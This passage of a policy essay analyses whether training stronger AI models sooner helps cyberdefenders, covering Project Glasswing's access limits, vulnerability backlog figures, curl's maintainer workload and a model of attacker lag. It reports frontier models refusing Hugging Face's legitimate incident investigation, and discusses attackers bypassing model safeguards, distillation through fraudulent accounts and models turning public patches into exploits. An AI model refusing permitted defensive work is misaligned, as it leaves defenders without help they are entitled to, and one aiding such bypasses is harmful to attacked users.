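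Defense and decentralization can conflict. Restricting access to a model that can attack computers may protect people, but it also lets the model's owner decide who gets protection first.

The case for restriction is strong when attackers can act faster than defenders can repair. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in limiting a cyber-focused model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted partners. Early users told Axios that these models were not radically more capable than their predecessors. The important differences were their speed and their ability to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack. A criminal who has a working exploit has much of what an attack requires, while the defender still has most of the repair left to do. If a developer released such a model to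 everyone on the same day, attackers would benefit first wherever repairs are slow. Restriction can also help people outside the vetted group, because when a partner fixes a browser, everyone who updates that browser gets the fix.

Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI opposes limiting such systems to a small group of approved partners, while Anthropic prefers tighter control. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that attackers don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. If she is right, keeping the best model from most defenders puts them at a disadvantage against criminals who can do harm with a weaker one.

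Restrictions on what a model will do can have a similar effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* reports that the first frontier models it tried refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting real attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on its own machines and rebuilt the timeline in hours. Decentralization helped defense in this one incident, but a program that recognized Hugging Face as a legitimate defender might have solved the problem without open weights, which attackers can also download.

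### The antitrust objection to Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, deputy director of the Thurman Arnold Project at Yale, raises a legal version of the worry about concentrated power. She warns in ProMarket that Anthropic's Glasswing consortium could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The consortium gives more than 40 companies exclusive access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, and the companies share technical information and best practices with each other.

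Singh thinks a court could object to the members sharing information, because the Justice Department holds that such exchanges can be illegal even when they don't lead to explicit price-fixing. A court might also view the arrangement as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders, which could be illegal without a detailed inquiry into its effects. Google can use the model to secure its browser, while smaller competitors cannot. If Anthropic later releases the model publicly, those competitors may be easier to attack. CrowdStrike is a member but smaller security firms are not, and Singh finds it unclear how Anthropic chose the members.

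Her argument is weaker if Anthropic picked the partners alone. An agreement is the key element of a Section 1 case, according to a Lawfare article about AI companies agreeing to pause. A company that decides alone who may use its product has not obviously agreed with anyone to exclude others. Singh calls the project a clear case of concerted action, but she claims only that it risks breaking the law, and she doesn't want to abolish it. She suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a plan. The review could limit how long the exclusivity lasts, what information members share, and whether they may use the model to improve their commercial products. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the pandemic. A letter does not rule out later enforcement but makes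 it much less likely.

Antitrust law protects outsiders from a closed consortium, but it may also discourage the shared slowdown that Pachocki hopes for. Lawfare explains that a company pausing by itself raises little legal concern but achieves little. If competitors formally agree to pause, they risk having the agreement automatically ruled illegal for restricting output.

Buterin describes central control as a spectrum, which suggests a practical compromise. A consortium concentrates much less power if it publishes its membership criteria, gives outsiders the fixes and ends its exclusivity on a set date. Such a consortium can still keep an attack-capable model from criminals while defenders make urgent repairs.

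### How "safety" changed its meaning

Critics have already accused AI companies of using the word "safety" while weakening its meaning. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups replaced the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, and used fear of an arms race with China to justify adopting military AI quickly at lower standards.

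In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The standard for what is acceptable should come from outside the argument, ideally from public deliberation. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of the four grades allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these limits with AI developers' claims that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", which give no number and don't define catastrophe. They say documents that make such claims can lead officials to approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

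The paper's evidence comes mainly from comparing company documents with engineering standards, and from examples such as the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. This shows that the definitions differ in ways that matter, but not that companies changed the words in order to weaken the standards, or how often an official approved a system because of the new vocabulary. Fields often use the same word differently without anyone meaning to deceive. The paper is also about adopting AI in the military, and it doesn't discuss d/acc or whether developers should train models faster. Some of its skepticism about AI capabilities is outdated, at least for software, since Mythos Preview has found flaws that people had missed for decades. It is still true, as the paper argues, that a general test score can't establish whether a system is fit for a particular job.

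The comparison with d/acc is imperfect because safety engineers had numerical standards that companies could depart from, and d/acc never had any. Without such standards, companies can more easily call their work "defensive", and misuse of the term is harder to prove. Calls for caution can raise the same suspicion. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's recent calls to slow down could become "performative restraint" while companies keep considerable power to define the risks.

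A company that calls its work defensive could adopt the discipline of a safety case by stating whom the work protects, from what attack, and how much it changes the difficulty of attacking and defending. A team that patches browsers could make a fair attempt at this. It is much harder for developers of general capabilities, because they can't list all the ways people will use them.

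## Find out what holds cyberdefense back

The defensive argument assumes that defenders lack capable enough AI models, rather than staff, money or equipment that can accept updates. Software is a good place to test this because people record when flaws are reported and when developers fix them, so we can see where delays occur.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw passes through six stages before a fix protects anyone. In discovery, a person or a model notices something in the code that looks wrong. In confirmation, which security staff call triage, someone reproduces the problem and decides whether an attacker could use it. Disclosure means telling the software's maintainers, usually in private. Repair means writing a correction and testing that it breaks nothing else. Release means publishing the corrected version, and installation means getting it onto the machines that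 run the old one.

These stages can take very different amounts of time. Suppose finding a flaw takes 10 days, confirming it 5, telling the maintainers 5, repairing it 14, releasing the new version 26 and installing it everywhere 120, or 180 days in total. A model that finds the flaw in one day would shorten the total by 9 days, or 5 percent, while halving the installation time would shorten it by 60 days, or a third. These numbers are illustrative, but anyone who wants a stronger model for cyberdefense should be able to supply real ones.

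Adding up days leaves out an important benefit of better models. They can find flaws that would otherwise never be found, and so never fixed. A fair test therefore has to count how many new flaws a model finds and how many of those end up with a fix installed.

### Project Glasswing's first seven months

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected defenders its Mythos Preview model, is the best-documented case. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by July 6, on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose.

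Anthropic published an initial update on May 22, halfway through that period. By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

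The update did not give the number of these flaws that the partners had fixed, and Anthropic delayed releasing most details until users had installed the patches. This is sensible because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

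Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes deployed. Anthropic has more to gain than any other developer from the claim that defenders need more capable models, but it says that other things hold them back more for now.

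### Keep the counts apart

Besides helping its partners, Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the May 22 figures to a security mailing list in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the figures for November 2.

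| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The first three rows are Anthropic's figures for its own program, and the last two are calculated from them. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced and nobody has checked yet. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent, to be valid. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without this outside review.

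The 629 patched flaws are 12.4 percent of the reports but only 1.7 percent of the candidates. The lower figure may understate the project's progress, because many candidates could be duplicates or harmless, while the higher figure overstates it by leaving out flaws that the firms have confirmed but nobody has yet reported. Both figures count a flaw as patched once a maintainer has released a fix. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it, so neither figure measures how well users are protected.

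Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in November, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. He could trace patches for about 4 percent of the reported flaws, whereas Anthropic counts about 12 percent as patched. The ledger showed only 15 more fixes than in September, although the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details from the ledger until its period of private disclosure ends, which may explain part of the difference, but the two sources don't reconcile.

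### How the backlog grows

Between May 22 and November 2, the dashboard's count of reports rose by 3,491 and its count of patches by 532. That is about 149 reports and 23 patches a week, so the backlog grew by about 126 flaws a week. Maintainers received more reports than this because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November count.

Over the same period, the patched share doubled but the backlog tripled, so someone who saw only the share might wrongly conclude that maintainers were catching up.

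If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws and maintainers kept patching 23 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost four years. If a stronger model doubled the number of reports and the rate of repair stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 275 flaws a week, more than twice as fast as it does now. If reports stayed at the present rate and maintainers doubled their rate of repair, it would grow by about 104 a week. To stop the backlog growing at the present rate of reporting, maintainers would have to patch flaws more than six times as fast as they do now.

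A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean growing danger. The flaws were in the software before anyone reported them, and maintainers seem to repair the worst ones first. In May they had patched 14 percent of the reported flaws that Anthropic estimated to be high or critical in severity (75 of 530), but only 2 percent of the others (22 of 1,066). Patches also take time, and Anthropic pointed out in May that it was still early in the 90 days that finders conventionally give maintainers before publishing a flaw.

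That excuse has since weakened, because by the end of August the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 had all been known for more than 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November. The share that was actually unpatched could be lower if Anthropic later removed many flaws as duplicates or missed patches that maintainers released quietly.

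The danger also depends on whether attackers can find the same flaws, and maintainers' experience suggests they may. *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, reports that different people may report the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, told the magazine that keeping a flaw secret is pointless if widely available tools can find it, because someone else can publish it the next day. If so, a flaw is less likely than it used to be to stay secret while its report waits for a maintainer.

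### Maintainers have to decide what matters

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, has given the fullest public account of a maintainer's workload. Curl has billions of installations. In 2025 it received a report of a possible security flaw about every 50 hours, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, and by spring 2026 it received one every day. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026) that about ten a day arrived for a stretch in October, and that he spent most of a week sorting them.

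Early AI-written reports were often nonsense, with invented functions and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for finding flaws at the start of February because of them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. He says nearly all the new ones are accurate, though much too long, and all of the hundreds that curl received in recent months involved AI. He attributes the change mainly to better tools. This is evidence that progress in AI can save defenders work, although here the time saved went into reading far more reports.

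The hard part of handling vulnerability reports is now deciding which ones matter. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. Higher-quality reports take longer to assess. If other projects are similar, a model that writes patches automates the shorter part of the work.

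A scan that Anthropic ran for curl in November shows how much this judgment matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email that listed 45 "security vulnerabilities", one of medium severity and the rest low. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, which don't endanger security, and three as no bug at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

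Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) identified something worth fixing, which is close to the 94.2 percent that Anthropic's outside firms judged valid. But only 11 percent met the curl maintainers' recently tightened standard for a vulnerability. Both figures can be correct. Calling every valid finding a vulnerability would overstate the security benefit for curl about eightfold.

Claude's severity ratings have a similar problem. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines published flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity suspects that the model made a generic judgment and that instructions from an expert in rating severity would improve its ratings. Adding those instructions would cost much less than developing a new frontier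 model, and defenders could try it today.

Confirming findings is also expensive. In his slides, Stenberg quotes the security company Contrast Security on a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 in AI fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. A model that did the scan for free would save $315, while one that halved the time to check each finding would save $64,000. Contrast sells security products, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look costly, but even if the review took a tenth as long, it would still cost far more than the scan.

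A stronger general model could have better judgment, which is probably the best reason to think that model skill still limits confirmation. But training a model specifically to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs could also improve its judgment, so anyone who argues for the general model should explain why that training would not be enough.

### Repair depends on who owns the code

Public evidence on automated repair is mixed. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, also tested systems that repair flaws automatically. But Anthropic's 45 reports to curl included several suggested patches, and Stenberg found only a few of them almost exactly right. More often, someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. The team dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems within two weeks,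 but that fast pace took intense work by people who already knew the code.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that ownership and staffing matter a lot. In May it reported that businesses had used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week for the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Claude Security then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model less capable at cyber work than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic didn't say how serious the businesses' flaws were. Still, the businesses patched about 30 times as many flaws a week with the weaker model, which is hard to explain if model skill determines how fast flaws get patched.

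A person still has to approve every patch that Claude Security suggests, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. This is reasonable, because one of the patches suggested for curl would have made it less secure. But a model that writes patches faster will eventually give reviewers more than they can read.

Open-source projects have few reviewers. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic is also short of reviewers. On October 8 it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 reports. Maintainers can request a scan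 and check the results themselves. Garrity objects that this shifts the work onto the people Glasswing promised to help.

When Elektroniktidningen asked Stenberg what help curl needed, he said he wanted customers who would pay for curl, so that he could pay people to work on it. He didn't ask for a better model. Money can only help so much, because security work requires rare skills and trust, and curl's team is small. AI and technology companies have begun to contribute, with support that includes $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers confirm and fix flaws, which the Atlantic Council calls "a genuine start".

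Changing the rules can also help. In late October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone could help assess and fix them. This gives up some secrecy but lets more people work on the reports, and it doesn't require a new model.

### A released patch still has to reach the machine

Large software companies seem able to release many more patches when they find more flaws. Stenberg's slides list 127 security fixes in one release of Google's Chrome browser, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. These companies have paid engineers and established ways of delivering updates.

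Their customers then have to install every patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that security teams would probably struggle to apply the patches and that "current patch cycles" were "not built for this environment", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). A phone can update itself overnight, but a water utility may have to test a patch on spare equipment and wait until it can safely switch off its pumps. Developing AI models faster won't provide spare equipment to a utility that has none.

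Some software is built into other products, which adds another delay. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and the maintainers patched it. A device with an old copy of the library may remain exposed until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner may have to replace the device or disconnect it from the internet.

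Since some patches will arrive late or never, Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping complete logs. These measures also help against attacks that exploit no software flaw. IT Brew cites a Verizon report in which about one in five incidents, excluding errors and misuse by insiders, began with an exploited vulnerability. Even perfect patching would not have kept attackers out in the rest. Models can also help against such attacks. Mythos Preview, for example, helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But a utility doesn't need a stronger model to know that it should require more than a password at login.

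### What stronger models add

Defenders can still gain from stronger models. Mythos Preview found old flaws in OpenBSD and in video software that might otherwise have remained for years longer.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the most useful comparison between models. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Soon afterwards, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in a later version of the browser, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found.

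This was not a controlled experiment, and Mozilla may have searched longer, spent more on computing or learned from the first attempt how to use the model. But the difference is large, and Mozilla also fixed the flaws it found. Mozilla has a capable security team and controls its own updates, so the model's skill may have been what limited its defense. The premise that defenders need a better model is therefore much stronger for Mozilla than for a volunteer project or a water utility.

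Tests of attacking skill also show a jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from beginning to end. Anthropic's summary omits the numbers of attempts and completions, which are needed to calculate the success rate. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is unreliable, but an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts without getting caught would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

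On a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm that lets the owner block the intruder before the twentieth attempt. The owner may also have already used the same model to find and fix the vulnerability. A cyber range measures what an attacker with the model could do in one simulated network, not whether real networks become safer once both sides have the model. Of the four kinds of outside evidence in Anthropic's update, only Mozilla's count measures repair. The other three measure attack, so they are mainly evidence about the threat.

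### General skill reaches attackers too

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result of" its general ability with software. This supports the view that general progress helps defense.

The same statement weakens any claim that general progress helps defense more than attack. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says the dangers came from "the same general improvements that every other lab is currently pursuing". (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) If other labs' ordinary work produces the same skill, attackers among their users will get it too, unless the labs' safeguards work.

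Attackers and defenders also share the discovery stage. Suppose both take 30 days to find a flaw. The attacker needs 5 more days to write a working attack, and the defender needs 60 more to get a fix installed. If they start together, the attacker has 55 days in which the attack works. If a model cuts discovery to one day for both, the attacker still has 55 days. But if both can now find ten times as many flaws, ten times as many are open to attack at any moment. To reduce this exposure, the defender has to shorten the 60 days, start earlier or find flaws before the software ships. Anthropic is right that catching bugs before release could make new software much safer, since users wouldn't need to install patches for them, but old software will stay in use for years.

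How long this lasts depends partly on how many serious flaws remain. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities to Platformer. On the optimistic view, models are one step past human ability, and there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws to find and fix. On the pessimistic view, every new model will reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. The curl results fit the optimistic view slightly better, since none of the scan's 45 findings was worse than low severity, though curl is among the most thoroughly audited programs in the world.

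Neither view easily supports training stronger models sooner. If the pool of flaws is finite, defenders could fix much of it with the models they already have, given enough people to do the repairs. If every new model reveals new kinds of flaws, training one sooner means defenders also have to repair those flaws sooner.

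## Work out whether going faster gives defenders more time

The argument for speed assumes that training a stronger model sooner lengthens defenders' head start over attackers. Whether that happens depends mostly on how other developers respond.

### A small model of the head start

Suppose, as a simple model, that defenders need D months to repair their systems once they have a new capability, and that attackers get an equivalent capability L months after defenders do. Defenders are then exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is at least as long as D. For example, with invented values of D = 6 and L = 4, they are exposed for 2 months.

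Suppose the developer brings the capability forward from June to March. If other developers copy the leader and always trail it by four months, attackers also get the capability three months sooner, so L stays at 4 and the exposure stays at 2 months. But if the attackers' supplier is a rival that works to its own schedule, the rival still finishes in October, so L rises to 7 and the exposure falls to zero.

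The developer could also keep its training schedule and restrict access. If attackers are waiting for the public release of this model, delaying the release by two months raises L to 6, which also removes the exposure. This works only if attackers have no other source.

| | Defenders get it | Attackers get it | Repairs finish | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | June | October | December | 2 months |
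| Faster training, followers copy the leader | March | July | September | 2 months |
| Faster training, rival keeps its own schedule | March | October | September | None |
| Original schedule, public release held back | June | December | December | None |

Most real followers probably fall between the second and third rows. If the leader saves s months and followers gain a share p of that saving, L grows by (1 − p) × s. In the example, defenders need two more months and the leader saves three, so faster training removes the exposure only if followers speed up by a month or less. If they speed up by a month and a half, defenders are still exposed for two weeks.

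D also varies widely between defenders. A browser maker that needs one month is safe in every row of the table. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its medical devices is exposed for 14 months on the original schedule and for 11 in the case most favorable to speed. The three extra months in that case eliminate exposure only for defenders who need between four and seven months.

Some preparations follow a schedule that doesn't depend on when a model arrives. A utility expecting new equipment in September can't get it sooner because an AI developer finished early. If followers copy the leader, defenders lose three months for these preparations relative to attackers. If followers keep their own schedule, defenders lose no time relative to attackers, but the developer still has three months less to prepare for its own model, including testing its safety, vetting its users and protecting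 it from theft. Holding back the public release doesn't reduce any of this preparation time.

### How far attackers trail

Nobody can observe L directly, because attackers don't announce what they can do. The usual substitute is the lag of open-weight models, since attackers can download these and remove the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of general capability.

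For hacking, the most careful measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

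The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and some for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The simulation is closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, but AISI gives its result less weight because it has few such networks and they contain no defenders who fight back. A full-length attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could afford more attempts.

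AISI warns against using the test to estimate a lag in biology, because it covers only cyber capabilities. AISI also warns that the test doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which are the jumps defenders worry about most.

Later figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber skills at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, it was far behind the best American models at attacking computers, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails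 frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model can be far behind in skill but only months behind in time if the best models have recently improved a lot.

A defender who needs six months to prepare would be exposed for two months if the lag is four months, but not at all if it is seven. The uncertainty in these measurements is therefore large enough to change whether the defender is ready in time.

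They also measure something slightly different from L. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published lags are nearly always the first kind. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. A bank needs to know when criminals will have the equivalent of April's best model, and this comparison doesn't show that. If the leader has just made a big jump, the wait may be longer than past lags suggest.

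*How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which is another reason to think the true lag is longer. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

But attackers don't have to rely on open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 less capable at cyber tasks than closed models already on public sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who can get around the safeguards on those closed models has a more capable tool than the best open-weight model.

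Attackers also don't have to find every flaw themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the source code, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker who can read the fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw, so defenders' head start on that flaw ends when the fix becomes public. Defenders could reduce this risk by getting updates to users faster, but not by training a stronger model sooner.

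### Why followers keep up

How much a faster leader speeds up its followers depends on how the followers make progress. They can copy the leader's methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several developers likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Learning that something is possible can also persuade others to try it.

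Copying methods still takes time. Even a follower who knew exactly what the leader had done would have to train a new model, which might take three months. In practice, followers also spend heavily on experiments to find out what works.

Distilling a stronger model is quicker. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation might cut several-fold the computing power a follower needs, and cut it further if the follower wants only a narrow skill. If hacking counts as narrow, a criminal's supplier might catch up in hacking sooner than in general ability. But much smaller models can't absorb everything a large one knows, and developers usually still have to teach reasoning through large-scale trial and error.

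Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, did this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, part of a follower's progress depended directly on when the leader released its model.

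Anthropic is an interested party, since it cites these campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a commentary on the Moonshot model, concludes that distillation from American models contributed at most a fairly small part of its strength, and credits Moonshot with doing well at the ordinary work of data, algorithms and training environments. This matters for the timing premise because, if Interconnects is right, Moonshot would have arrived at about the same time without distillation, and an American developer that went faster would gain most of the months it saved. The developer would gain fewer months if followers depend on Anthropic's models as much as Anthropic says.

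The history of the lag doesn't show whether followers are copying the leader. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. If followers simply copied the leader, the gap would vary less. A steady lag wouldn't prove copying either, because both groups could be advancing at the same rate for independent reasons, such as better chips. A more informative test would be whether followers release models sooner when the leader hurries and later when it delays. A developer that claims going faster will give defenders more time should be able to show such evidence.

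MiniMax was reacting to a release, and outsiders can't easily distill a model that only selected defenders can use. A developer that trains a model faster but restricts access to it may therefore lengthen defenders' head start, though much of the gain comes from the restriction.

Theft is the worst case because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability without training anything, which can reduce L to almost nothing however early the developer finished. A developer that goes faster by spending less time on its own security could therefore shorten the head start.

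### Lengthening the head start through access

Differential access is a direct attempt to raise L for a finished model. Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It announced the general release of Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models, 63 days later, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Whether the head start ended after 63 days depends on Fable 5's safeguards, which block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If attackers could get around the safeguards immediately, L was about two months, and a defender who needed six months was exposed for four. If the safeguards hold, attackers have to wait for an equivalent model from someone else. Anthropic's first partners therefore had a head start of at least 63 days, assuming nobody stole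 or matched the model earlier.

Other defenders had much less time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that 150 organizations joined on June 2. They had the model for one week before the general release. They included power and water utilities, which often repair their systems slowly, while April's partners included companies like Google and Microsoft that can update their products quickly. It makes some sense to start with companies whose repairs protect the most people, but giving each defender enough time would mean giving the slowest ones access first.

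Defenders can also lose access. Cyber Security News, a small trade site, reports that on June 12 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted model, for all its Glasswing partners while it worked with the US government to restore service. For a defender midway through repairs, a month without the model could increase D by as much as a month. A program that makes defenders depend on one company's model needs a fallback, such as an older model they can keep using.

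Since then Anthropic has tried other ways of helping defenders without giving everyone an attack tool. In August it began offering code scans by Mythos 5, in which customers see what the model finds but can't use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Someone who steals a list of flaws in one company's code can't easily turn it into a general hacking tool. Anthropic would still have to check that customers own the code they submit, because otherwise a criminal could submit a victim's software.

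All three tiers of the expanded verification program of October 6 include Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks than the public gets. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. So the program now mainly controls what people may do with the models, whereas Glasswing at first controlled who could use the model at all.

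OpenAI also has a trusted-access program, and its Daybreak effort is meant to spread software patching widely. In the head-start model, wider access lowers D for many defenders, but it also tends to lower L because each added user might leak or misuse the model. Tighter access does the reverse. Which is better depends on how many of the added users will repair something.

A more basic objection is that restriction no longer works. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit these capabilities to benign actors. That may be true in the long run, but differential access could only ever delay attackers. A six-month delay helps a defender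 who can finish repairs in that time much more than one who hasn't started.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

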